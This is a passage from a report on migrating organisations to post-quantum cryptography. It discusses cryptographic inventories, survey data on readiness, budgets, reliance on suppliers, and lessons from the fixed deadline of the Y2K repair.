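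In the interviews, people in finance said that the lack of clear dates made it difficult to define what the migration required and to persuade boards and other non-technical colleagues to act. One said that without official timelines, post-quantum cryptography seemed like something for the future. A practitioner in transport expected to wait until a quantum computer was operational, but recognised that it might then be too late to react. Asked what would prompt organisations to act, 46% of survey respondents chose stronger evidence of the threat, such as reports of successful attacks, and 48% chose requirements from a government or regulator.

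The finance interviewees were complaining partly about the lack of a deadline, which a government can set even though nobody can announce Q-Day in advance. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published target dates at the end of March 2025, just after the interviews and the survey had finished, so the study records what people said when they had neither a government deadline nor a date for Q-Day.

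The most common concern in Entrust's survey was about finding where cryptography is used, with 41% of respondents worried about their ability to do this in their own organisation. An official deadline would not resolve that concern.

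## Cryptographic inventories: how they are made and why they stay unfinished

A cryptographic inventory is a record of where an organisation uses cryptography, which methods it uses, and who is responsible for each use. Official migration plans usually start with one, because staff can't replace RSA in a system if they don't know the system uses it.

Programmers usually call a cryptographic library instead of writing the cryptography themselves. That library may be inside a product the organisation bought, on a device someone installed ten years ago. No single search method covers all of these places, so organisations combine several.

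### How the search works

One way to build an inventory is to scan the organisation's own network, much as researchers scan public websites. Staff can also record live traffic and check which cryptographic methods each pair of computers agreed to use. Both techniques show what systems actually do, which may differ from what the documentation says. But a scanner can't reach a server behind a firewall that blocks it, and neither technique finds encrypted files that never cross the network.

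Recorded traffic also leaves out methods that a server would accept but that nobody used during the recording. In *Migrating to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Young (2022) told US agencies to list those too, even old methods that a system keeps only for outdated clients.

Another method is to search the software itself. *Post-Quantum Discovery as a Governance Capability* (Zelenovic, Taghizadeh et al., 2026) describes tools that search source code for calls to cryptographic libraries, names of algorithms, and keys typed directly into the code. Other tools look for similar traces in compiled programs. These searches can find cryptography in a program that runs once a year, which a week of recorded traffic would probably miss. However, they also find code that never runs, and they can't always tell which algorithm a program will use, because that may depend on a settings file or on the computer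 at the other end of the connection. At a conference in October 2026, Emily Fox, a security architect at the software company Red Hat, told agencies that they need data from running systems as well, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Post-Quantum Readiness Starts With Visibility, Experts Say*.

Certificates and keys are easier to list because certificate issuers keep records, as do the hardware modules and cloud services that store keys. An export of these records gives the algorithm, key length and expiry date, but it won't show every program that relies on a certificate, and it omits any key that an administrator created by hand on a single server.

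For software that runs on a supplier's computers, the organisation often has to ask the supplier what cryptography it uses. O'Shei (2026), in *Post-quantum migration breaks on network plumbing*, argues that asking whether a supplier is "post-quantum ready" reveals very little about how its product behaves when running. A supplier could truthfully answer yes because its newest version supports ML-KEM, even if the customer runs an older one. It is more useful to ask which algorithms the installed version uses, what it uses them for, and whether the customer can change them.

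Tools cannot examine every system, so the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, requires a manual inventory every year. OMB's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024) explains that staff must research each piece of hardware and software to find out what cryptography it uses.

### Turning the results into one list

Many discovery tools produce a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a machine-readable list of cryptographic assets and the things that depend on them. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. The software list might show that a payment program contains the OpenSSL library. A CBOM could also record that the program uses OpenSSL to sign receipts with a 2048-bit RSA key, and identify the key.

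An organisation with several tools gets several CBOMs. Bill Newhouse, who leads the migration project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked at the October conference, "how many are you going to get, and what are they connected to?" A code search might find RSA in a program, a network scan might find it at an address, and an issuer's records might contain an RSA certificate. Staff have to work out whether these are three uses of RSA or one, and add facts that no scanner can detect, such as how long the data must stay secret and who can approve a change.

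Zelenovic and colleagues published an anonymised part of a real organisation's register. The table below shows the register's entry for a payment gateway, a server that connects to outside payment networks. The right-hand column gives the most likely source for each item.

| Field | Entry | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A mix of RSA and elliptic curves | Network scan and certificate records |
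| Purpose | Encrypted connections in which both ends prove their identity with certificates | Network scan |
| Data lifetime | 10 years | Data-retention rules |
| Migration time | 4 years | Estimate by technical staff |
| Owner | A payments executive and the head of application security | Management decision |
| Supplier | External payment networks | Contracts |
| Ease of changing the cryptography | 2 out of 5 | Technical review |
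| Strength of the evidence | High | Judgement of whoever merged the results |
| Next step | Obtain suppliers' post-quantum plans and set up a test environment | Migration team |

The organisation assumed that a CRQC was eight years away. The gateway's data lifetime and migration time, added together under Mosca's rule, came to 14 years. Because this was six years longer than the assumed wait for a CRQC, the organisation put the gateway in the first of its four migration waves.

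The score of 2 out of 5 measures crypto-agility, the ability to change cryptographic methods without rebuilding the systems that use them. On an agile system, an administrator can change the algorithm by editing a configuration file. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026) tells US agencies to specify the algorithm in such files rather than in the compiled program, so that they can change it without waiting for a new software release. He also warns that the systems that store keys must be able to handle the new types of key.

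Editing the gateway's configuration would not be enough, because the payment networks at the other end must also accept the new method. O'Shei notes that post-quantum keys and signatures can also overflow fixed-size network buffers or use up a small device's memory. So an entry marked "configurable" is only a prediction until someone has tested the change. In Entrust's survey, 26% of respondents said their organisation had fully implemented a crypto-agility strategy, but the question did not cover whether anyone had tried replacing an algorithm.

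To rank its systems, the organisation in the case study used a formula:

Priority = 0.4 × criticality + 0.4 × exposure + 0.2 × weakness of evidence

Criticality and exposure are each scored from 1 to 3, and weakness of evidence from 0 to 2. The gateway scores 3 for criticality, 3 for exposure and 0 for weakness of evidence. Its total is 2.4, at the bottom of the top band of 2.4 to 2.8. Poor evidence raises the score, so a critical system that nobody understands is given higher priority.

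The published entries don't always follow the rules. The system that connects the organisation to its business partners holds data that must stay secret for eight years, and its migration takes three. The total of 11 years exceeds the assumed eight, but the register marks the system "Borderline" instead of exposed. A fleet of devices in sorting centres has the maximum score of 2.8 but is in the second wave. Committees could override the formula to allow for suppliers' readiness. That might explain the fleet's place, since it depends on its manufacturer, but it doesn't explain the partner system's "Borderline" rating.

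### What a 14-month search found

The register belongs to a large European company that handles post, digital identity, financial services and payments. Zelenovic and colleagues call the company Organisation A. It decided to find out where it used cryptography before planning any replacements. Over 14 months, its tools covered 148 computing environments, scanned 24,350 endpoints and catalogued 87,200 certificates. Because scanning can disrupt a live service, the company started with its most valuable systems and widened the search in stages.

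About 68% of the cryptography in the inventory was RSA and 32% was elliptic curves, so essentially all of it needs replacing. After comparing the results with its data-retention obligations, the company identified 12 critical services, less than 3% of its portfolio, as exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. These services held data that had to stay secret for more than 10 to 15 years. The study's best argument for making an inventory is that it allowed the company to concentrate on these 12 services.

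The search was much less successful at establishing who was responsible for the cryptographic assets. For about 40% of them, it was unclear whether an infrastructure team, an application's owner or an outside supplier looked after them. Without an owner, nobody can approve downtime, organise the tests or decide when to reverse a failed change. Zelenovic and colleagues consider unclear ownership the largest obstacle they found.

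The evidence was also incomplete for older systems. The register's entry for a mainframe that settles payments in batches lists RSA and some custom cryptography with low confidence, and gives the supplier as "unclear". The next step listed is to assign an owner and search again. In other cases, the company knew which supplier controlled the cryptography but couldn't find out when the supplier would replace it.

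The study covers only one company, which is anonymous, so outsiders can't check the results. It also doesn't report how many environments or endpoints the company has in total, so 24,350 could be nearly all of them or only a small part. The search may have missed some exposed services, so there could be more than the 12 reported.

### The US federal inventories

The US government has run the longest test of mandatory inventories. In November 2022, Young, then the head of OMB, ordered agencies to submit an inventory by 4 May 2023 and every year after that until 2035. The following month, Congress put the duty into law with the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act, which provides for each agency to "establish and maintain a current inventory" (U.S. Congress, 2023).

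The lists were incomplete by design. Agencies had to include their high-impact systems, their most valuable assets, and any others especially exposed to quantum attack, such as those holding data that would still be sensitive in 2035. They could leave out ordinary systems for the time being, and the order didn't apply to national security systems. For each listed system, agencies had to report the algorithm, its purpose, the key length, the software vendor, where the system was hosted, and how long its data needed protection.

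Young also gave CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, a year to publish a strategy for automating the work. CISA published its *Strategy for Migrating to Automated PQC Discovery and Inventory Tools* in September 2024, about ten months late and after the second round of lists was due.

In practice, agencies took their existing lists of valuable assets and recorded each one's cryptography in a spreadsheet. Newhouse told a panel covered in FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that this was practical for some agencies and less so for others, and that it came with no new funding. Stephen Hunt of the software supplier HCLSoftware told the same panel that agencies complete an inventory for compliance and then shelve it. He added that a list might be accurate when delivered and "stale the next week".

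Federal agencies' progress was still uneven in 2026. Rosa Underwood, a cybersecurity adviser at the General Services Administration, which buys technology for them, said they ranged from unprepared to partially prepared. She said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Go Beyond Planning as Post-Quantum Deadlines Near* that agencies "are mandated to have already started inventory", a modest standard three years after the first lists were due. She suggested that the Pentagon might be further ahead than a small body such as the Surface Transportation Board because it has more resources.

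Vought's June 2026 timetable again assigns 2026 and 2027 to inventory and planning. That phase will end more than four and a half years after the first deadline. This doesn't prove that the earlier rounds failed, because agencies' systems have changed and the original order covered only some of them. Vought writes that the inventories have already identified legacy systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate, and OMB used the lists to estimate the cost of the federal migration.

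But GovCIO Media & Research reports that the government does not publish its tracking of the inventories, so outsiders can't tell whether the 2026 lists were more complete than those of 2023, or how many of the listed systems have since moved to post-quantum cryptography. A legal duty with annual dates can get agencies to submit lists, but there is much weaker evidence that it gets them to keep a current inventory, which is what Congress wanted.

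### Why surveys disagree about visibility

Companies' own accounts of their inventories vary widely. In Entrust's survey, 43% of respondents said their organisation had what the report calls "full or complete visibility" of its cryptography. That figure counts everyone who gave a score of at least 7 out of 10, so it includes some who reported substantial gaps. In DigiCert's survey, 44% said they had created a cryptographic inventory, but some of those inventories may not have been updated since.

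*The PQC Confidence Gap* (2026), published by Axiad, which sells security products, reported a much higher figure for a more demanding claim. Three quarters of respondents said they maintained a continuously updated inventory of every certificate, key and algorithm. The research firm Centiment surveyed 315 security and IT leaders in July 2026, all at American organisations with at least 500 employees. If the surveys had measured the same thing in similar organisations, fewer people should have claimed a continuously updated inventory than claimed to have created one at all.

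Differences between the samples could explain part of the gap. Axiad surveyed only American organisations, while DigiCert's respondents included people in Britain and Australia, and Entrust's included people in Canada, Europe and Asia. Seniority may matter too. In Axiad's survey, 90% of chief information officers and chief information security officers claimed a continuously updated inventory, compared with 33% of the architects and engineers who manage the certificates and keys.

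Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration* that Axiad cautioned that its group of specialists was small. The 33% is therefore only a rough figure. Pogorelec suggests that the difference may arise because executives claim more than their teams can verify, or because the specialists don't know about inventories that other departments keep.

Other answers in the survey favour the first reading. Axiad found that 22% of respondents claimed a capability in one answer and named its absence as a top obstacle in another. It also found that 51% had never formally tested whether their public servers supported post-quantum key exchange. At least a quarter of all respondents therefore claimed a continuously updated inventory without having run that test, which is one of the easiest parts of the search.

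Some executives may have been thinking of certificate-management software, which can update its list automatically but doesn't find algorithms buried in code. Even senior people's answers depend on how the question is worded. The research firm Omdia ran a separate survey for DigiCert (2026) of more than 400 staff at director level or above, in organisations with over 1,000 employees. Only 22% said they had fully assessed their systems for future cryptographic risks, and 47% cited manual tracking, such as spreadsheets, as a challenge. The share of organisations with a complete and current inventory is probably well below Entrust's 43%.

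### When an inventory replaces the migration

Staff install software, suppliers change their products and certificates expire, so even a complete and accurate inventory soon needs correcting. Inventory work is also comfortable, since counting certificates seldom causes an outage, unlike changing the payment gateway, and the team can report more certificates found every quarter. Because nobody knows when Q-Day will come, it is hard to overrule a manager who wants another year of discovery.

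Most of the next steps in the 12 published entries of Organisation A's register are plans, surveys or further studies. The closest to deployment are the gateway's test environment, a pilot of post-quantum certificates and a new signing option for security logs. That may be reasonable so soon after the search, and the study ends too early to show what happened next. After 14 months of work, the company could describe its exposure much better, but the study reports no reduction in it.

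Migrating without an inventory leaves weak points nobody knows about. A bank could move its public website to ML-KEM but leave the connection to its customer database on RSA, still exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later". An incomplete inventory can also cause failures. OMB points out that many systems won't send data if they can't set up an encrypted connection, so upgrading one can cut it off from another that nobody knew was connected to it. A single system that can't change may also prevent others from migrating, which is a good reason to look for such systems early.

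This is a strong reason to have an inventory, but not to finish it before doing anything else. Tools miss things however long they run, and some dependencies only appear when a team tries the new cryptography. O'Shei argues that finding out what breaks under real network load "is where the migration work actually happens". At the October 2026 conference, Jay Gazlay of CISA urged agencies to run frequent pilots of monitoring tools on their live systems. He estimated that this could save three to four months of a modernisation effort lasting several years.

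Research gives little guidance on how complete a cryptographic inventory should be. Shakya, Costello and Arachchilage (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of how developers can adopt post-quantum cryptography. None of the studies on implementing it in software covered how to identify cryptographic assets systematically. Most of the evidence came from laboratories or other early-stage settings.

A sensible compromise is to limit the first search and start migrating the most exposed systems while the rest of the search continues. Organisation A didn't need to find owners for the other 40% of its assets before asking the payment networks when they would support post-quantum connections.

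## Budgets, responsibility and dependence on suppliers

Even a limited start costs money, and most organisations set their budgets once a year. Post-quantum projects are at a disadvantage in that process because the managers who propose them can't say in which year the spending will pay off. Many of these projects also have no single person to argue for them, and much of the work has to wait for suppliers.

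### An undated project in an annual budget

Suppose an insurer's head of security has $2 million for next year and three proposals that would each cost $1 million. The first would automate the renewal of web certificates. Entrust explains that the CA/Browser Forum, which sets industry rules for certificates, is cutting their maximum life from 398 days to 47 by 2029, in steps that began on 15 March 2026. If staff who renew certificates by hand fall behind, the company's websites will stop working on dates known in advance. The second would fix the weaknesses that let criminals break in last spring, an attack the board remembers well. The third would begin the post-quantum migration.

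If the finance director asks what the company would lose next year without the third project, the answer is probably nothing it would notice. A CRQC is unlikely to appear within twelve months, and if an attacker records the insurer's traffic, the loss won't show up in the accounts. Postponing the project for a year therefore seems harmless, and it may seem just as harmless the year after. A manager asking for Y2K money could at least say that the company needed the repair before 2000.

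Survey answers fit this account. Pogorelec reports that respondents to Axiad's survey most often named competing security priorities as an obstacle, followed by budgets and the need for more guidance from regulators. Of the 27% who claimed every sign of readiness the survey asked about, nearly half said the migration was still losing out on priorities and budget.

Projects with deadlines can help the move to post-quantum cryptography as well as compete with it. Software that can renew a certificate every few weeks could later install one with a post-quantum signature, so the insurer's first project would include some of the work needed for its third.

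An official date doesn't guarantee funding. In its guidance for 2026 budgets, the White House told federal agencies to keep refining their estimates of the migration's cost, according to GovWin IQ's *OMB's Cybersecurity Priorities for Agency FY 2026 Budgets*. In June 2026 an executive order set earlier dates, but "subject to the availability of appropriations", which means agencies depend on Congress for the money. The research firm Forrester points out in *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* that the order relies on savings from shared purchasing, joint training and cloud services instead of new funding. Forrester expects the migration to compete with everything else in agencies' security budgets.

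### What the migration would cost

The best-known cost estimate is for the US federal government. In July 2024, the Office of Management and Budget told Congress that migrating priority systems to post-quantum cryptography between 2025 and 2035 would cost about $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars. The estimate excluded national security systems, for which defence and intelligence officials were preparing separate estimates.

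The total is based on the agencies' annual inventories. Each agency estimated the cost of migrating the systems in its inventory, taking into account the equipment and networks involved. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, used those estimates to project a cost for the whole government.

Some systems could not accept new algorithms, either because the old ones were fixed in hardware or firmware (the software built into a device) or because the equipment lacked the capacity. OMB says replacing such systems accounts for "a significant portion" of the total cost, but gives no percentage. The Stack's *Where's the US's federal post-quantum security leadership?* says the money is "mostly" for this purpose, which is a stronger claim than OMB's.

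OMB described the agencies' figures as rough, and later evidence suggests that the inventories behind them were incomplete. For *Quantum Computing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked whether each of 24 agencies had an up-to-date inventory, had identified the funding it needed, and was testing post-quantum cryptography. Only one agency fully met any of these requirements, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026). Most inventories omitted some of the agency's high-impact systems or most valuable assets. One department told GAO that its unclassified systems supported more than 4 million endpoints, over 160 times as many as Organisation A scanned in 14 months.

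GAO attributes the gaps partly to a lack of expertise and of any process for working out the funding needed. If an agency left a system off its list, it probably omitted its cost too, so $7.1 billion may be too low for the systems it was meant to cover. It could also be too high in places, because an agency that had never migrated a system might overestimate the cost. The audit ran from February 2024 to September 2025, so some of the inventories it examined may have been better than those used for the estimate.

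The estimate also predates the faster timetable. Agencies now have until the end of 2030 to move their most valuable and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment, and until the end of 2031 for signatures, as the law firm Wiley explains in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*. Spread evenly, $7.1 billion is about $650 million a year over the original eleven years, but would be about $1 billion a year over the seven years from 2025 to 2031, before adding the cost of replacing equipment early. The comparison is rough because the 2024 estimate included some systems that the new dates may not cover.

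There is less evidence on costs for companies. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) says that only a few serious cost analyses exist, and relies on one by the consultancy BCG. BCG estimates that an organisation with an annual IT budget of $1 billion could complete the migration for about $25 million if it started immediately, but might pay $50 million if it delayed until 2035. It puts the cost for carmakers at $400 million to $750 million, because they have to update systems built into fleets of vehicles, compared with $10 million to $20 million in manufacturing, utilities and transport.

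*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum* (2026) cites a TechRadar report of another widely quoted figure, a Moody's estimate that the migration could take about 2.5% of corporate IT budgets. BCG's $25 million is also 2.5% of its example company's $1 billion annual IT budget. The two firms may have reached the same answer separately, or one estimate may be circulating under two names. It is also unclear whether the 2.5% applies to one year's budget, which would be $25 million for BCG's example company, or to every year's budget for a decade, which would be $250 million.

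*Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration in Australian Real-Time Payment Infrastructure* (2026) gives a more detailed estimate, based on a simulation of 13 Australian financial institutions. In the model, the institutions together spend $21.4 million in the first year, mostly on running old and new methods side by side and upgrading hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that store keys. They spend $7.6 million in the second year and $1.5 million a year after that. The first two years come to about $2.2 million per institution, for payments alone. If costs are 50% lower or higher, the first-year total ranges from $10.7 million to $32.1 million.

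All these figures are forecasts or model outputs, not audited records of company or bank spending. Good records may be slow to appear even after migrations finish, because much of the cost is likely to be recorded as part of routine upgrades. An average may also be a poor guide to any one company's costs. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) argues that a country's costs depend on the size and age of its digital infrastructure. If the same holds for companies, an insurer with thirty-year-old claims software could pay far more than a new insurer with the same IT budget.

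### Who has the money, and who is responsible

Budgets appear to have become a bigger concern. When Entrust asked about the quantum threat and the migration, 39% of respondents named an inadequate budget among their greatest concerns, up from 31% a year earlier. The share naming a lack of support from senior leaders and the board rose from 27% to 33%.

Entrust itself doubts that budgets have become much more of a problem and suggests that other worries have eased. The share of respondents concerned that the new algorithms might be insecure fell from 40% to 32%, and the share worried about having enough computing power for them fell from 38% to 31%. Respondents could choose up to three answers, and the published percentages add up to exactly 300% in both years, so nearly everyone must have chosen three. A person who stopped worrying about the algorithms therefore had to pick something else,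 and "budget" could rise even if nobody's budget had got tighter.

Entrust's reading is plausible, but a real squeeze on budgets would produce the same pattern. Another question in the survey gives some support for a squeeze. Asked about the systems that issue and manage certificates, 42% of respondents named budget and resources as a main source of change and uncertainty, up from 30%.

Other evidence suggests that money is available. In a 2026 survey by Sectigo, which sells certificates, 83% of organisations had allocated some budget to quantum readiness for the next year, and 93% of those expected their investment to grow over the next two to three years. *Security leaders brace for an overhaul of public key infrastructure* (Woollacott, 2026) reports these results but does not give the size of the budgets. An insurer that budgeted only for a consultant to write a plan would count among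 the 83%, and its head of security could still tell Entrust that the budget was inadequate.

Axiad found that 46% of organisations had no single named person in charge of the migration, but most of these shared the responsibility within a team. Pogorelec reports that 39% of respondents had such a team, which leaves only about 7% with neither a leader nor a team. The headline of Pogorelec's article, which describes the 46% as having "no one leading" the migration, therefore overstates the result.

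A team can run a migration, but shared responsibility makes it harder to fund. At the insurer, the network team would pay for new equipment, while the claims department owns the medical files that the equipment would protect. Each can reasonably wait for the other to make the request. When Entrust asked respondents who was most responsible for their organisation's cryptographic strategy, the most common answers were the chief information officer (24%) and the chief information security officer (22%). More than half named somebody else, including 8% who named a technician.

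Among government respondents, 66% had no single person in charge. This may already have changed, because the June executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to appoint a migration lead, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). That period ended on 22 July, in the middle of Axiad's survey, but some of the government respondents may work for states or cities, which the order doesn't cover. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* says the lead reports to the agency's chief information officer. In a follow-up memo, OMB also asked agencies to involve their wider leadership and include funding and staffing estimates in their migration plans, MeriTalk reports. Those estimates could matter as much as the appointments, since a lead without a budget can do little more than coordinate.

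### Waiting for suppliers

Even an organisation with a budget and someone in charge of the migration can't migrate a product until its maker supports post-quantum cryptography. An insurer may be ready to replace RSA in its claims software, but only the software company can change the code. Federal agencies are in much the same position because they use largely the same commercial products as everyone else. Hong Kong's banks listed this kind of dependence as their top obstacle.

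Suppliers have their own reasons to wait. A company that makes card readers has to redesign them for larger keys and signatures, test them and get them certified before it can sell any. If its customers are asking for lower prices and longer battery life, it will probably work on those first. The customers, meanwhile, may be waiting for a post-quantum reader before they set aside money for one. Both sides are acting sensibly, but the reader doesn't get made. A large buyer can break the deadlock by refusing to buy the old kind, and a dominant supplier can break it by switching before customers ask, as Cloudflare did for websites.

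Certification can add another delay. US agencies rely on a programme in which independent laboratories test cryptographic products and NIST certifies the results. Canada, Japan and several industry regulators use the same certificates. By July 2024 more products were waiting than the programme could handle, and OMB expected the post-quantum migration to need much more capacity. NIST was expanding the programme, but a supplier that starts late could still face a long wait for certification after finishing its product.

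Buying a ready-made service is often the quickest solution, but it prolongs dependence on suppliers. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model* argues that countries that buy foreign products can migrate sooner and more cheaply, but will need foreign suppliers again each time the cryptography has to change. Similarly, a company that moves its systems to a cloud provider may get ML-KEM with almost no engineering of its own, but it will have to wait for the provider again if someone later finds a flaw in ML-KEM.

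### When waiting saves money

The cheapest time to change a device's cryptography is usually when the device is due for replacement. Suppose a water company bought 1,000 controllers in 2021 for $2,000 each. They last ten years, and their cryptography is fixed in the chip. If the company waits until 2031 and buys post-quantum controllers at the same price, it spends $2 million it would have spent anyway. If it replaces them in 2027, it loses four of their ten years of use, worth about $800,000.

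Waiting until 2031 only works if a post-quantum controller is on sale by then. Otherwise, the company will have to keep worn-out controllers running or buy another set of the old kind, which would normally stay in place until 2041. The company doesn't need to replace its controllers yet, but it should already be asking the manufacturer what it will sell in 2031.

Waiting can also save money when a cheaper fix is coming. In the Australian study, upgrading the firmware of a hardware security module typically costs $5,000 to $15,000, while a module that can't take the upgrade needs replacing at full price. A bank whose supplier has promised new firmware for next year has a good reason to wait. If the supplier has ruled out an upgrade, the bank gains little by waiting unless its modules are near the end of their lives.

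Other kinds of delay only move the cost to a later budget. The insurer still has to find its RSA keys and work out who owns them, and the job may grow as staff install more systems that use RSA. If many organisations put the work off until just before the same official deadline, they will also compete for the same specialists and testing laboratories.

BCG's warning that delay could double the cost of migration may not persuade a finance director. A cost that doubles over ten years grows by about 7% a year, so on those figures alone, a company that expects to earn more than that on its money would be better off waiting. But the figures leave out the harm from any data that attackers record in the meantime, and much of that harm could fall on the company's customers.

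Past changes of cryptography suggest that equipment and suppliers can delay a migration for a long time. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* reports that replacing DES, an old encryption standard, with AES took 16 years, and that replacing the MD family of hash functions, which compute short fingerprints of data, with the SHA family took 10. These two cases don't prove the paper's conclusion that the post-quantum migration can't take less than ten years, because they show how long organisations took, not how quickly they could have moved. They are still a good reason for a company with long-lived equipment to find out its suppliers' plans before its next purchases.

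## How a date that could not move organised the Y2K repair

Old equipment, missing inventories and slow suppliers held up the Y2K repair too, but the people in charge knew exactly when they had to finish. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, reported that many US government systems were 20 to 25 years old and poorly documented. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that many companies and public bodies found out during the work that their lists of systems were inaccurate or didn't exist.

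The Y2K fault arose because early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, such as 35 for 1935. In 1997, a program could work out the age of someone born in 1935 by subtracting 35 from 97. In 2000, the same program would subtract 35 from 00, get minus 35, and might refuse a pension to a 65-year-old. Representative Stephen Horn, who led the House of Representatives' oversight of the repair, warned in the Congressional Record (1997) that the fault could affect millions of people whose benefits depended on their age.

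Programmers could either store all four digits of the year or keep two and set the program to read low numbers as years in the 2000s. With a cut-off of 30, for example, 05 would mean 2005 and 67 would still mean 1967. Neither change was difficult, and most of the cost came from finding the dates among millions of lines of code and testing the repairs, as Brown and Campbell (1999) explain in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report.

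### Counting backwards

GAO divided the work into five phases. In the awareness phase, an agency explained the problem to its leaders and appointed someone to run the programme. In assessment, it listed its systems and decided which mattered most. In renovation, it repaired, replaced or retired them. In validation, it tested the results, and in implementation, it put the repaired systems into use.

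Because systems had to work by 1 January 2000, GAO could calculate when each phase had to end. Formal testing usually finds 80% to 90% of software errors and the rest appear in use, so agencies had to finish final tests by autumn 1999 to leave time for corrections. GAO expected testing to take more than a year, so agencies had to finish renovating their systems by mid-1998. An agency still assessing its systems in late 1997 was already at risk of missing the deadline.

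OMB, which supervised the federal programme, set its own dates for "mission-critical" systems, the ones an agency needed for its main work. In February 1998 it moved the target for finishing these systems from November 1999 to March 1999, according to GCN's *OMB pushes year 2000 cost estimate up by $785 million* (1998). It also expected agencies to have checked and corrected their links with states, local governments and companies by January 1999, as GCN's *OMB moves up 2000 deadline* (1998) reports.

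These were administrative deadlines, and OMB could have moved them again. But any agency that finished after March 1999 used up part of the nine months set aside for fixing whatever still went wrong. A manager planning a post-quantum migration can estimate the length of each phase in the same way, but has no final date to count back from.

The date also helped settle arguments about money. GAO told agencies that they might have to postpone or cancel new systems to pay for the repair. A manager who lost funding for a new system could ask for it again in 2000, but the repair had to be finished before then.

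### Testing and ranking by date

Because a date triggered the fault, staff could trigger it early. They could copy a system onto separate computers, set the clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, and see what happened. They could repeat the test for 29 February 2000, which some programs would reject because most years ending in 00 are not leap years. GAO recommended an isolated test site so that the false dates couldn't contaminate live records.

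A program that worked alone could still fail when it exchanged data with others. Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) describes a five-step testing approach that began with the underlying equipment and individual programs and ended with chains of connected systems. Banks tested these chains most extensively. Brown and Campbell report successful tests of cross-border payments involving 34 payment systems and 500 financial institutions.

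Tests could also show that people were worrying too much. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected failures in 2% to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and traffic lights. After analysing tests from the last quarter of 1999, they lowered that estimate to 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000, according to the Senate Special Committee. By then, many organisations had paid to check or replace their equipment.

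GAO also told agencies to rank their systems by business impact and by when each was likely to fail, because many would fail before 2000. For example, a program that opened one-year benefit claims would first have to handle a 2000 date in January 1999, while a program that only recorded each day's payments would run normally for another year. If both were equally important, the agency could safely repair the claims program first. Organisation A had no similar failure dates to guide it when it ranked its cryptographic systems, and had to assume a single date for a CRQC.

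### Keeping score in public

Because the end date was fixed, anyone could use a progress report to estimate how many systems would be ready in time. In May 1997, 21% of the government's mission-critical systems were ready, according to OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* (1999). By February 1998 the figure was 35%, an increase of about 1.6 percentage points a month. At that pace, about 56% of the systems would have been ready by the March 1999 target and 70% by the end of that year. In November 1998, Government Executive (1998) reported a similar projection by Horn, who estimated that nearly a third of the systems would be late.

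Horn's subcommittee also gave agencies letter grades, starting in 1996. The government's overall grade fell from D-minus in February 1998 to F in June (Nextgov, *Rep. Horn gives agencies 'F' for Y2K work*, 1998). It rose to D in September, when six agencies failed (Government Executive, 1998), and to C-plus in February 1999, when Horn said he felt "a little joy that agencies are actually listening" (Government Executive, 1999). The final grade was B-plus (Daté, *Horn issues final Y2K report cards, chastises agencies that still aren't ready*, 1999).

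OMB also responded to poor progress inside the government. In June 1998 it required 15 agencies to report monthly instead of quarterly, and six of them had to include John Koskinen, the president's Y2K coordinator, in their monthly senior management meetings, according to Government Executive's *OMB cracks down on Y2K slowpokes* (1998). The agencies also had to submit monthly plans so that OMB could compare their progress with what they had promised, according to OMB's *6th Quarterly Report*.

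Horn based his scores on what agencies reported about themselves, and agencies could improve their percentages by shortening their lists of mission-critical systems. GCN reports that senior managers in several agencies dropped systems from that category. The Defense Department listed 2,915 mission-critical systems in early 1998 but only 2,106 in December 1999. Some of the missing 809 may have been obsolete, but the same amount of work would have produced a lower final percentage on the original list. GAO asked for common definitions of each phase, which OMB adopted in April 1998, and many agencies hired independent testers to check their results.

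It is also hard to know how much the grades helped. The big improvement came between late 1998 and early 1999, just after Congress approved $3.35 billion in emergency money and as the deadline approached. The money and the deadline would probably have sped up the work even without report cards.

### Getting companies to disclose their readiness

Companies needed to know whether their suppliers would be ready, but a supplier that answered honestly risked losing customers, or being sued if its answer turned out to be wrong. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, responded by reminding public companies, investment funds and bond-issuing cities that its anti-fraud rules covered their Y2K disclosures. It also took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness.

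The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, signed on 19 October 1998, limited companies' liability for statements they made in good faith. It also eased their fear that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law. According to the Senate Special Committee, the wider push for openness led industries to check on one another. Telecoms companies assessed the power industry, banks assessed telecoms, and power companies assessed both.

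Some firms remained cautious about what they disclosed despite the law. In a survey presented to the Senate in July 1999, 22% of firms said they were better prepared than their lawyers allowed them to say. Brown and Campbell point out that such silence could lead customers to make unnecessary preparations. They also warn that public scrutiny gave companies a reason to sound more confident than the facts justified.

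### What it cost

In December 1999 federal agencies expected to spend $8.38 billion on Y2K over five fiscal years. This figure excluded replacements they would have bought anyway and the federal share of the states' costs. Brown and Campbell estimated the cost for the whole country at around $100 billion. They were confident that it would be at least $50 billion and thought it unlikely to exceed $150 billion.

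The yearly national figures below come from International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm that surveyed 1,145 North American companies and 1,043 small businesses in early 1999. They include government spending but leave out legal fees and embedded chips in non-computer equipment. The figures for 2000 and 2001 are forecasts.

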